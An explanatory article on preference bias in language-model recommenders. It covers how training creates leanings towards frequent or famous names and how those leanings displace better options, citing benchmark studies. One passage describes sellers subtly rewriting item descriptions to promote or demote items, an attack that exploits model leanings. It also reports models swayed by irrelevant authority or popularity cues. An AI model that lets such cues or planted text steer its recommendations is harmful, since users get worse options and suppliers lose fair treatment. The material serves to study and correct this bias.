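# Preference bias in large language models and its effect on recommendations

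## What preference bias is and when a leaning becomes a fault

Preference bias in a large language model (LLM) is a tendency to favour some options in its recommendations when neither the user's needs nor the quality of the options justifies it. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. People ask these systems which laptop to buy, which dentist to see or which paper to read, and the answers steer money and attention towards the options they recommend.

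Online shops and streaming services were using recommender systems before LLMs existed. Most of these systems rely on collaborative filtering, which records what people clicked, bought or rated, finds users with similar records, and offers each of them what the others liked. Such a system represents a film as an ID number with a history of ratings. An LLM works from text, including the reviews, adverts and forum posts about the film in its training data, and can match those to a request in ordinary words. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of this change. It lists clearer explanations and easier user control among the gains, and new forms of bias among the risks.

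A leaning is a model's stable tendency to favour some kind of item, person, idea or source, whether or not it does harm. A leaning counts as preference bias only when it changes a recommendation without good reason. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a good reason.

### How an LLM comes to recommend something

The simplest case is an open question to a chatbot, such as what to watch tonight. The model generates titles piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. It doesn't choose from a catalogue, so nobody can inspect a list of the candidates it passed over. It is unlikely to mention an item that rarely appears in its training text, and it cannot mention one that appeared after training ended unless someone supplies the information. In *Chat-REC*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2023) encountered this second limit with the ChatGPT of the time, whose knowledge stopped in September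 2021. It could not recommend films from 2023 until they added descriptions of the new films to the prompt.

An LLM can also rank an existing list, as in the main *Chat-REC* experiment. A conventional recommender first picked 20 candidate films for a user. Software then put these into a prompt with the user's profile (for example, a 24-year-old technician) and past film ratings, and the LLM returned five of the candidates. *Uncovering ChatGPT's Capabilities in Recommender Systems* (Dai, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested three ranking formats: scoring items one at a time, choosing between two, and ordering a whole list.

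A model given a list of candidates can consider all of them, but the list itself can influence its choices. In *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems*, a survey of search and recommendation, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that LLMs often favour items at the beginning or end of a list and neglect the middle. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) treats open recommendation and re-ranking as separate tasks. This distinction also matters for bias, because a model might rank a small brand fairly whenever the brand is on the list and still never name it unprompted.

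Agents also act on their choice. When a user asks for a replacement water filter, the model searches, compares the options and buys one. Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep a memory of the user, use search and other tools, and revise their decisions before settling. An agent also names and ranks, because the search terms it writes draw on its training and it must then order the results. The user receives one filter and may never learn what else was on offer.

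### A broad definition with thin support

The definition that most easily fits all of this comes from Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, which also tests models for truthfulness, safety and privacy. They class preference under fairness, along with stereotypes and disparagement, and define it as a model's "stronger tendencies or preferences" towards some kinds of people, things or ideas. They say these tendencies can make its answers less neutral and objective.

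The definition is usefully broad, since models recommend surgeons and newspapers as well as toasters, but it doesn't distinguish a fault from good judgement. A model that strongly tends to recommend licensed electricians over unlicensed ones would arguably meet it.

Huang and colleagues also write that recent studies have found this bias can affect the quality of recommendations. They cite three papers, all from spring 2023, and none was designed to measure a leaning.

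In one of them, *Chat-REC*, Gao and colleagues tested whether an LLM could improve on a conventional recommender's list for 200 users from MovieLens 100K, a standard collection of film ratings. On a measure that rewards putting well-liked films near the top, where 1 is perfect, the best LLM version scored 0.3802, against 0.3425 for the strongest conventional system. The closest they came to testing for bias was shuffling the 20 candidate films, which lowered the score to 0.3653. This drop is hard to interpret because the original order was the conventional recommender's own ranking. Shuffling removed that information as well as changing the films' positions, so a model indifferent to position could also have scored lower if it had used the ranking as a clue.

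*Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which ChatGPT recommended items in reply to recorded conversations. On the film conversations, its ten suggestions recovered only about 17% of the target films. The researchers attribute much of this to the test itself. One recorded user wanted something for a night with friends, and ChatGPT's list, which opened with *The Hangover* and *Bridesmaids*, counted as a miss because the correct answer on file was *Black Panther*. The researchers then had another LLM play a user who could answer questions and react to suggestions, and used a second model to match ChatGPT's replies to the catalogue. With these changes, the figure rose to 44% in free conversation. The researchers caution that their method may not fully capture problems of fairness or bias, so the paper is an odd source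 to cite for the harm that bias does.

The third paper, *Uncovering ChatGPT's Capabilities in Recommender Systems*, has research questions about performance, cost and the use of examples in the prompt. Together, the three papers support the view that LLMs can recommend, sometimes rather well, but they offer little evidence on whether leanings make the recommendations worse. Leanings may still do so, and other early work comes closer to addressing the question. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT leaned towards popular items, by an amount that varied between datasets, though this doesn't by itself show that anyone got worse recommendations.

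### Why refusing to choose is the wrong standard

Some benchmarks measure preference with a simpler test that involves no recommendation. *TrustLLM* (2024), a broad benchmark of trustworthiness, included questions that each offer the model two contrasting ideas, ideologies or ways of life. According to QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar that runs the same test, the model should decline to pick, and its score is the percentage of cases in which it declines.

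Huang and colleagues built a newer version. One LLM generates pairs such as capitalism and socialism, witty jokes and slapstick, or natural remedies and pharmaceutical solutions. Another turns the pairs into questions meant to draw out a preference less openly, and a further step varies the wording. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 79.56% for Yi-Lightning to 99.56% for Mixtral-8x22B, with GPT-4o at 94.67%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are of historical interest.

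According to the TrustLLM project's website, most models stayed neutral when asked plainly but did much worse when told to choose. *MultiTrust* (2024) ran a similar test on models that handle images as well as text and found the same pattern. In the LLaVA family of open models, refusals fell almost to zero when the models were told to choose. The score largely measured how readily a model declined to choose, and it didn't show which option the model would pick when it did choose.

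Declining to answer is not always neutral either. *TrustGPT* (2023), an earlier benchmark, counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "language model". It points out that a model may refuse more often when a question concerns one social group than another, and that this unevenness may itself be a sign of bias.

The deeper problem is that a recommender exists to choose. A model that refuses to say which of two car seats fits a small car doesn't help the parent who asked, even though the refusal would earn full marks. Nor should a model stay neutral between natural remedies and pharmaceutical drugs when someone has a serious bacterial infection. *TrustLLM* draws much the same distinction in its test of moral choices. Where one action is clearly right, the model is expected to pick it, and the test treats refusal as correct only where neither action has a clear moral advantage.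 Most requests for a recommendation have better and worse answers. Refusal is still appropriate for questions like whether capitalism is better than socialism, which no fact about the user's need can settle.

Another reason to judge models by their choices rather than their stated attitudes is that the two can conflict. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), researchers first asked models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms across a range of tasks, and the models consistently rated the humans higher. When the researchers then showed the models performance records for both and asked them to choose one, the models generally chose the algorithm, even though its record was worse.

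### Equal treatment at equal quality and equal need

A usable standard must allow the model to choose between options but rule out unjustified choices. Equal treatment does both. If two options meet a user's need equally well, the model should be equally likely to recommend either, whatever their other differences. A user's need is what they asked for, or what they would choose if well informed.

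In symbols, let *u* be the user's need, *q* how well an option meets it, and *z* everything else about the option, such as its name, its country of origin or its place on the list. With the rival options held fixed, the standard requires

P(recommended | *q*, *u*, *z*) = P(recommended | *q*, *u*).

A model has a preference bias if changing *z* alone changes the probability. A model without this bias can and should still favor the better option.

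Research on search engines uses a similar idea. Dai, Xu and colleagues treat bias as a mismatch between the distribution of results a system returns and the distribution it would return if it reflected objective fact. They reserve the word "unfairness" for a mismatch with human values, which change over time. In their view, a search system should ideally judge documents on their content, regardless of source. Equal treatment applies the same principle to products and people.

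Looking at the distribution of a model's answers also helps avoid the common mistake of inferring bias from a single answer. When two brands tie, the model has to name one. If it names the same one in 95 of 100 ties, it has a leaning. Experimenters can find out what drives the leaning with a name-swap test, in which they change only the name attached to an option and measure how the recommendation changes.

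Preference bias is hard to measure because nobody observes quality or need directly, so studies rely on stated requirements, past ratings or expert labels. These labels can be badly wrong. In the *Black Panther* case, one film stood in for every film that might have suited an evening with friends. Past ratings are also skewed, since people mostly rate films they had already heard of. A name-swap test avoids much of this problem because the option's description stays the same in both versions, whatever the option's quality. The test is less reliable when the name itself gives the model accurate information about the option.

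### What only looks like preference bias

Recommendations can be lopsided for reasons other than preference bias, and a study that doesn't rule these out will overcount the bias. The most obvious reason is the user's own taste. If a user says they dislike horror, the model should leave out horror films. The same applies to tastes shown in the user's past ratings. A taste the model guesses from a surname or job title is different, because the user may not have it.

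Reputation is harder to separate from bias. When product descriptions reveal little, it is reasonable to favour a manufacturer with a long record of reliable washing machines. The preference is bias only if it is stronger than the record supports.

Sometimes the preference comes from the operator, the business that builds a product on top of the model. A shop's chatbot may put the shop's own brand first because the shop told it to. If that instruction is the only cause, removing it also removes the preference. Such instructions can still leave the customer with a worse product, and undisclosed paid placement is a serious problem in its own right, but changing the model's training would not address the cause of either problem.

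Sellers can also influence what a model recommends. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe textual attacks, in which someone subtly changes an item's description to promote or demote it, and they consider recommenders built on LLMs especially vulnerable. An experimenter can test for this by rewriting all the descriptions in the same flat style. Manipulation by sellers and the model's own leanings can overlap. If a model ranks glowing prose above plain prose no matter who wrote it, a seller can manipulate the model by exploiting that existing leaning.

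### Who loses

Preference bias can harm users, suppliers or both. A supplier is the seller, author, doctor or other party whose item the model recommends or passes over. The developer is the company that builds the model.

Suppose Khan and Doyle are plumbers in the same town, equally good and equally priced, and a chatbot always names Khan. Someone with a leaking tap loses nothing, but Doyle loses every customer who asks the chatbot. If Doyle were the better plumber, the person with the tap would lose too, and the loss would grow with the quality gap, which is how much better the best option meets the user's need than a rival does.

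A model's preference can harm suppliers even when the competing products are equally good. A test that offers a model two identical products under different names can therefore prove unequal treatment, and with it a potential loss to the maker of the neglected product. It cannot show harm to users, because neither product is worse. Showing that requires a test in which one product is better and the model passes it over.

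## How training gives a model its leanings

If a chatbot always recommends Khan over Doyle, though the two are equally good and nothing in the prompt explains the choice, the cause is the model's training. The model first learns to predict text, then developers adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, and some shops train it further on their customers' purchases. Each stage can create a leaning or strengthen an existing one.

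### Predicting text

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The model's probabilities gradually approach the token frequencies in that text.

Suppose the training text contains reviews of three invented blenders, and every favourable review ends with "I recommend the" and the blender's name.

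| Blender | Reviews | Favourable | Recommendations in the text | Probability after "I recommend the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvane | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 0.60 |
| Kessel | 400 | 75% | 300 | 0.30 |
| Pim | 125 | 80% | 100 | 0.10 |

The model names Norvane 60% of the time and Pim only 10%, even though Pim has the most satisfied owners. This is an accurate prediction of the text, because 60% of the recommendations name Norvane. But it is poor advice, because the number of recommendations a blender gets depends on how many people bought it as well as on how good it is. Praise still matters, because if Norvane's reviews were all complaints, its name would never appear in a recommendation, however many reviews it had. If the software always picks the most probable token, it will name Norvane every time instead of 60% of the time.

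A real model also learns from tests that compare blenders directly, so frequency doesn't necessarily decide the answer. Few developers publish their training text, which makes it hard to check how much frequency matters. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used Olmo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in its 7.4 trillion tokens, then asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular. The ranking built from the larger model's answers had an average correlation of 0.795 with the ranking by count, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was lowest for products, at 0.722.

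Mozafari and colleagues conclude that counts in the training data shape these judgements more than real-world popularity does. Their correlations don't quite establish this, because the counts also correlate with Wikipedia page views (0.755) and the paper gives no correlation between page views and the models' answers. Judging a brand popular is also different from recommending it.

A causal test requires changing the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, ran such a test using factual questions, such as which of two countries is larger. The training text of OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo generation, mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, though Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France. The researchers trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a little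 practice at such comparisons. Early in training, the models picked the country that had appeared more often. Later they picked by position in the question, and then by area.

When the researchers resampled the ordinary text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early reliance on frequency became much weaker. When they balanced the practice examples too, it almost disappeared, and the models learned to choose the correct answer sooner. When practice examples made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never got beyond choosing by position. Even late in training, models trained on ordinary frequencies were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order, although a phase was missing for some tasks and model sizes.

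Models therefore seem to fall back on frequency, most strongly when they have learned little about the quality in question. This makes some sense, because writers mention larger countries more often (the correlation is 0.62) and probably mention good blenders more often than bad ones, which is partly why reputation is so hard to separate from bias. However, Chan and colleagues tested facts, not recommendations, so applying their findings to blenders is an inference.

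*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) uses the term "corpus salience" for a model's tendency to favor names that appear often in its training text. An answer has room for only a few brands, and the rest are left out. The paper argues that corpus salience alone would make recommendations more concentrated than the actual distribution of brand sizes.

### Learning from human judgements

Developers next show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In the common method, they use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the LLM to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps the LLM from drifting too far from its earlier version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the LLM on the choices themselves. Either way, the data record which answer people chose but not why, so training can reinforce any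 trait that the chosen answers tend to share, even one that doesn't make them better.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features of an answer: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had one LLM write an answer and then rewrite it with more of a single feature, for example by turning prose into a list. A second rewrite removed the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. They used 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair.

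The four reward models and three LLM judges tested chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. The preference for structure is less worrying because people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. On average across the five features, the reward models favored responses that had the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them (−0.12).

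Part of the explanation may lie in the reward models' own training data. When only one of two answers used a list, human raters had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before the change. These results concern the form of an answer. A reward model that favors lists will change how a chatbot presents three blenders, but the experiment does not show that it changes which blenders the chatbot recommends.

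A taste for familiar wording could affect the choice of blender more directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favour text that is typical, meaning predictable, because people find familiar and easily processed material more convincing. *Verbalized Sampling* models an answer's score as

score = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the pretrained model) + noise,

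where a positive α means that raters reward typicality for its own sake. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another. Typical text may also be clearer, however, and a correctness rating wouldn't capture that, so some of the effect could be a reasonable response to better writing.

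The consequences follow from the mathematics of training. If β is the strength of the penalty on drift, the best available policy for the LLM gives each answer a probability proportional to

(pretrained probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. For example, suppose β equals α, which makes γ 2, and the raters know nothing about blenders and find all three recommendations equally helpful. Squaring 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Norvane's probability rises and Pim's falls close to zero, although the raters had no opinion of either.

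Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining: asking the model for several answers, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. At best, the method would restore roughly the pretrained probabilities for the blenders, where Pim still has a one in ten chance.

Raters can also favour particular names. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added a signature to each answer in a public dataset, using first names that signalled a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who favoured some of the names. The average bias was about 1 in log-odds, so a rater with that bias, choosing between two equally good answers, would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. After DPO, a model that had started out balanced gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

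The model can end up more biased than its raters because, in the ideal solution, a reward advantage of *θ* multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(*θ*/β). With *θ* at 1 and β at 0.5, even odds become 7.4 to 1, or 88%. A smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, raises them further. Ferrara and colleagues correct for this by giving each annotator an extra parameter that accounts for their bias, so that the LLM doesn't learn it. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but the method works only for features that the developer declares in advance.

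### Fine-tuning on purchases

A shop that wants recommendations from its own catalogue can fine-tune an LLM, which means training the finished model further on examples of one task. Each example pairs a customer's past purchases with the title of the next one. When the model is in use, software makes it spell out titles from the catalogue and ranks them by probability. For a prompt *x* and a title made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the score is

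P(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token can lower a title's score but never raise it. The usual remedy is length normalisation, a method from machine translation that averages the log-probability over the tokens. This amounts to taking the *m*-th root of the product. Here are both scores for three invented toys, counting each word as one token.

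| Title | Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Puzzle | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Wooden Farm Animal Memory Game | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.051 | 0.552 |
| Captain Comet and the Robots | 0.1, 0.5, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.546 |

Suppose only one toy in the catalogue has a title beginning "Wooden Farm". Those two words identify the toy and are as probable as "Moon Puzzle", but the next three words halve its score without helping to identify it. Length normalisation overcorrects for this. The words "Captain Comet" are half as probable as "Moon Puzzle", and the rest of that toy's title is almost certain to follow, so averaging over five tokens instead of two puts it well ahead of Moon Puzzle.

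In *Decoding Matters* (2024), Bao, Zhang and colleagues named this overshoot amplification bias and called the near-certain tokens behind it ghost tokens. Their correction drops length normalisation and, to make the suggestions more varied, adds a second recommender that ignores text. On video games, the full method put the customer's actual next purchase in the top ten 7.67% of the time. Restoring normalisation cut that to 6.59%. On books the difference was only 0.01 percentage points, so the harm from normalisation depends heavily on the catalogue.

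Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, point out that dropping normalisation brings back the advantage of short titles. They measure a title's length by the decisions it contains. If the catalogue allows *n* possible next tokens, the token chosen counts for log₂ *n* bits, so a token with no alternative counts for zero. The score is the average log-probability, with each token weighted by its bits. Suppose 1,024 different words can start a toy's title and four can follow each of them, after which every title in the table has only one possible ending. The first word counts for 10 bits, the second for 2, and the rest for none. Moon Puzzle and the farm game now tie at −1.46, while Captain Comet falls behind at −2.03.

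Long titles also distort how the model reads a customer's history. They add more tokens to the prompt and so draw more of the model's attention, the weighting it uses to combine information from different tokens. Li and colleagues corrected for this too. Their full method beat the strongest competing method by an average of 16.82% on NDCG@5, a measure that gives more credit when the right item is nearer the top of a list of five. Most of the gain came from the scoring correction. On toys, NDCG@5 rose from 0.0123 to 0.0192 with that correction alone and to 0.0195 with both.

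Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *IGD* that 56% to 73% of title tokens in four Amazon datasets do not help identify the item. Standard fine-tuning gives errors on all tokens equal weight, so the model quickly masters the easy endings of titles while it still predicts the decisive words badly. Lin and colleagues reduced the weight of the easy tokens in training and adjusted the scoring, which raised the share of correct items in the top ten by an average of 18.9% over Bao and colleagues' method. On books, almost all of the improvement came from the change to training.

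Fine-tuning can also make a model give more weight to the task instructions than to the customer's purchases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, masked parts of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. Before fine-tuning, the instructions and the purchases had about equal influence. Afterwards, the instructions had 4.69 times as much influence as the purchases for toys and 6.58 times as much for clothing. The researchers call this context bias and attribute it to the training examples, in which the same instructions accompany every purchase but any given item in a customer's history appears only occasionally.

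Wang and colleagues blanked out the purchase history and ranked the catalogue by the probability the model gave each title without it. Nearly 80% of the model's top recommendations came from the most probable fifth, which accounted for only about 20% of what customers later bought. Some excess is expected because those items start with a high score, but a model that used the history well would overcome much of it. The correction gives more weight in training to tokens that the model predicts badly without the history. It improved NDCG@10, the same measure for a list of ten, by an average of 24.29% over the best competing method. On toys, it reached 0.0203, against 0.0158 for ordinary fine-tuning.

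These are large relative gains on very low scores. The main experiments in all four studies used Amazon data and small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The findings on length also apply only partly to a chatbot that answers an open question, because it doesn't rank a fixed catalogue of titles.

### Tracing a leaning to one stage

Testing the same model before and after a training stage, as Wang and colleagues did, shows when a leaning appears but is weaker evidence of its cause. In the blender example, Norvane's share is 60% after pretraining and 78% after training on human ratings. Someone comparing the two results would attribute the 18-point rise to the raters, but the raters favor typical answers, whichever brand those answers name. If most of the reviews had named Pim, the same raters would have raised Pim's share instead.

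A successful correction doesn't show where the bias came from either. In Li and colleagues' comparison on toys, Lin and colleagues' method, which mainly changes training, raised one recommender's NDCG@5 to 0.0191, while Li and colleagues' own method, which mainly changes scoring, raised it to 0.0195.

The effect of a training stage also depends on the data used in it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 that were trained on different data but went through the same stages of imitating example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The variety of answers fell most during imitation when the examples came from only two teacher models, and most during DPO when the examples were broader. On some tasks, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is not a flaw.

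Results may also differ depending on whether a model writes a recommendation or ranks a list. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after the text-prediction stage made a model's writing more predictable but barely shifted its judgments towards predictable writing. A leaning in open answers could therefore come from a later stage than a leaning in rankings, so an experiment should test both.

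Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators' votes can show how their biases differ, but not the bias they all share. If every annotator prefers answers that name Norvane, the votes look the same whether naming Norvane makes those answers better or the annotators simply like the name.

A convincing experiment would change the data at one stage and hold the others fixed. To test a leaning between two equally good blenders, Norvane and Pim, researchers could train one model on the original text and another on a copy with the two names swapped throughout. Each model would then go through two separate versions of the human-judgement stage, one with the original names and one with the names swapped. A name-swap test on the four finished models would show whether the leaning changes sides with the pretraining text or with the judgements, and therefore which supplied it. If the leaning follows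 the text but grows stronger after rating, that would fit the account of typicality bias, with the text setting its direction and the ratings its size.

Outsiders can't run this on a commercial model because they don't have its training data or intermediate versions. They could run it on small models, and the phases that Chan and colleagues saw in theirs reappeared in a model about 200 times larger.

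## How a leaning displaces the better option

A leaning harms the user when it makes the model leave a better option out of its answer. How often this happens depends on how strong the leaning is and how much better the other option is. A simple model of choice shows how these two factors interact.

### Quality plus bias

Suppose each option *i* has a quality *q*ᵢ, meaning how well it meets the user's need, and a bias *b*ᵢ, which covers everything else that makes the LLM more or less likely to pick it. In the model, the chance of recommending option *i* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ), so with *n* options

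P(*i*) = exp(*q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / [exp(*q*₁ + *b*₁) + … + exp(*q*ₙ + *b*ₙ)].

Economists call this a logit model and use it to describe human shoppers. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) applies the same family of models to rankings by AI systems and credits the ranking version to Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975). In these models, equal treatment means that every option has the same bias.

In an invented example, a user wants a backpack that holds a laptop, keeps out rain and fits under an airline seat. One of five backpacks does all three, and the other four do two each. Each need a backpack meets adds 2 units of quality. One of the four has a famous name, which gives it a bias of 1.5.

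| | Best backpack, no name bonus | Best backpack, with bonus | Famous rival, no bonus | Famous rival, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals meet two needs | 65% | 50% | 9% | 30% |
| Rivals meet one need | 93% | 88% | 2% | 7% |

In both rows, the bonus multiplies the famous backpack's odds against any other backpack by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. It does less damage in the second row because 4.5 times a very small chance is still small. More generally, if the best option's share is *s* and the rival's is *r* before the bonus, the best option's share afterwards is

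*s* / [1 + *r* × (exp(*b*) − 1)].

A leaning is therefore most damaging when it favours a rival that was already a strong contender.

The loss also depends on how many options the user sees. In Plackett's extension, the LLM fills second place by applying the same rule to the remaining options. In the first row of the example, the best backpack makes the top two 90% of the time without the bonus and 82% with it, a loss of 8 points instead of the 15 for first place alone. The full 15-point loss applies when an agent buys one backpack without showing the user a list.

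The model assumes that a leaning is equally strong however large the quality gap between the options, and that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. Experiments can test both assumptions.

### A rival that falls one requirement short

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, BiasRecBench, that controls the quality gap between the best option and its rivals. They reasoned that a capable model will find the best option despite its leanings if the gap is wide, and that its choices will be mostly noise if there is no gap. They therefore made the best option only slightly better than the others, in 200 cases each of paper review, shopping and hiring, with around five options per case.

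In paper review, the best option was an accepted paper with an average reviewer score above 7, and the weaker options were borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6. In shopping, the best product met every requirement in the search, and the weaker ones missed one. In hiring, the best candidate had the right education, experience and skills, and the weaker ones had two of the three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not among the models tested, wrote the weaker options.

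The researchers then attached a cue to one weaker option in each case. An authority cue might be a Google DeepMind affiliation on a paper, a famous brand on a product, or a chief executive's endorsement on a résumé. A popularity cue might be 12,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a best-seller label on a product. The researchers mainly measured accuracy, the share of cases in which the model picks the best option, with and without the cue. They also recorded how often the model picks the option with the cue and how often its choice stays the same.

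The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers added each cue.

| Task and cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review, authority | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
| Paper review, popularity | −25.5 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
| Shopping, authority | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Shopping, popularity | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
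| Hiring, authority | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Hiring, prestigious background | −10.5 | +0.5 | −10.0 | +6.5 |

Developers have since released newer models, but among those tested, the newer Gemini was no safer than the older one. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in hiring fell from 83.5% to 41.5% when the weaker résumé included an endorsement. Step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent the problem either. In paper review, an authority cue cut a small Qwen model's accuracy from 78% to 51%, and the accuracy of a version trained to reason from 77% to 56%.

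Not all of this loss is preference bias. Tang and colleagues treat the cues as irrelevant to quality, but some would be good evidence if they were true. One authority cue is a statement that three senior conference officials recommended accepting the paper. The prestigious-background cue adds an MIT degree to a candidate's résumé, and education is one of the three hiring criteria. Accepting such claims too readily is a different fault from favoring famous names for their own sake.

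Some of the benchmark's answers are also questionable. In the case the researchers describe in detail, the shopper searched for a stainless steel deep frying pan. DeepSeek-R1 first chose a 12-inch pan with a three-layer base, which the benchmark counts as correct. After "Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" labels appeared on a rival, the model switched to it and cited the labels. But the rival was a stainless steel pan 5.5 inches tall, sold as a deep frying pan, so the shopper may have preferred it. Accuracies without a cue were also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the hiring tests, so the smaller changes in the table mean little.

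In the most direct test of the choice model, GPT-4o again chose among job candidates, but the gap between the best candidate and the rivals was wider because the rivals now met only one of the three criteria. With the narrow gap, an authority cue had cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. With the wide gap, accuracy was 98.5% without the cue and 99.0% with it. A prestigious background lowered accuracy by 7 points with the narrow gap but did not lower it with the wide one.

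The choice model predicts this result even if the leaning stays just as strong. With the narrow gap, the candidate who received the authority cue won 13.0% of the time before it and 26.5% after, which corresponds to a bias of about 0.9. With the wide gap, that candidate had almost no chance to begin with, so the same bias would lower the best candidate's win rate by about one percentage point, or two cases in 200, too few for the test to detect. A benchmark of easy choices could therefore miss a leaning that matters in closer ones.

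### A known name against a better rating

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested the effect of brand names. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and active ingredients. If the models had treated the products equally, they would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time, but they recommended it in all 670 trials.

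Reputation can be a good reason to choose between options that are otherwise equal, so this result is less damning than it looks. Users need to know whether the model still recommends the better-known name when a rival is better.

A leaning toward a real brand usually did not displace a better option in Chu and Hou's tests, which paired the real brand with one invented brand and gave the invented one a growing advantage. At equal specifications, the invented brand won about 4% to 6% of the time. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, it won 64.3% of the time. Drawing a straight line between these results, the researchers estimated that the invented brand would win half the time with an advantage of about 0.075 stars, a price 7.3% lower, or 1.6 times as many reviews. They tested no advantage between zero and 0.1 stars, so the exact threshold is uncertain. When the invented brand was clearly better,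 the real one won only 3.0% of the time.

The models varied widely around these averages. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. A larger rating advantage alone never raised Claude's figure above 42.5%, so the model still chose the known brand more than half the time.

The results also depart from the choice model in two ways. When specifications were equal, the real brand's odds of beating a single invented brand were between about 16 to 1 and 27 to 1. If the same odds held against each of nine invented brands, the real brand would win roughly 64% to 75% of the time in a list of ten, yet it won every time. The effect of ratings is also more abrupt than the choice model predicts. If a second 0.1 stars had helped as much as the first, the invented brand's win rate would have risen to 98%,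 but it reached 76.7% and then levelled off. Averaging across models accounts for much of that plateau, but a fixed bias doesn't explain why Claude's figure stopped at 42.5%.

Chu and Hou's description of the brand as a tiebreaker fits better. The model's choice depends mostly on the specifications when they differ, and on the name when they look the same. In another experiment, they varied the specifications of one product in a list of ten and recorded its rank. With middling specifications, the product ranked 1.5 on average under a real brand and 5.6 under an invented one. With very good or very bad specifications, the name made almost no difference.

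Overall, specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rank and brand only 1.2%. Those percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied the specifications, so brand would explain more in a shop full of similar products.

The pattern also held for USB-C cables and AA batteries. Anker and Duracell won every trial at equal specifications, but when the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, it beat Anker 43.4% of the time and Duracell 67.3%. A general distrust of unfamiliar names would not explain the difference between those two rates, because the rivals were unfamiliar in both cases.

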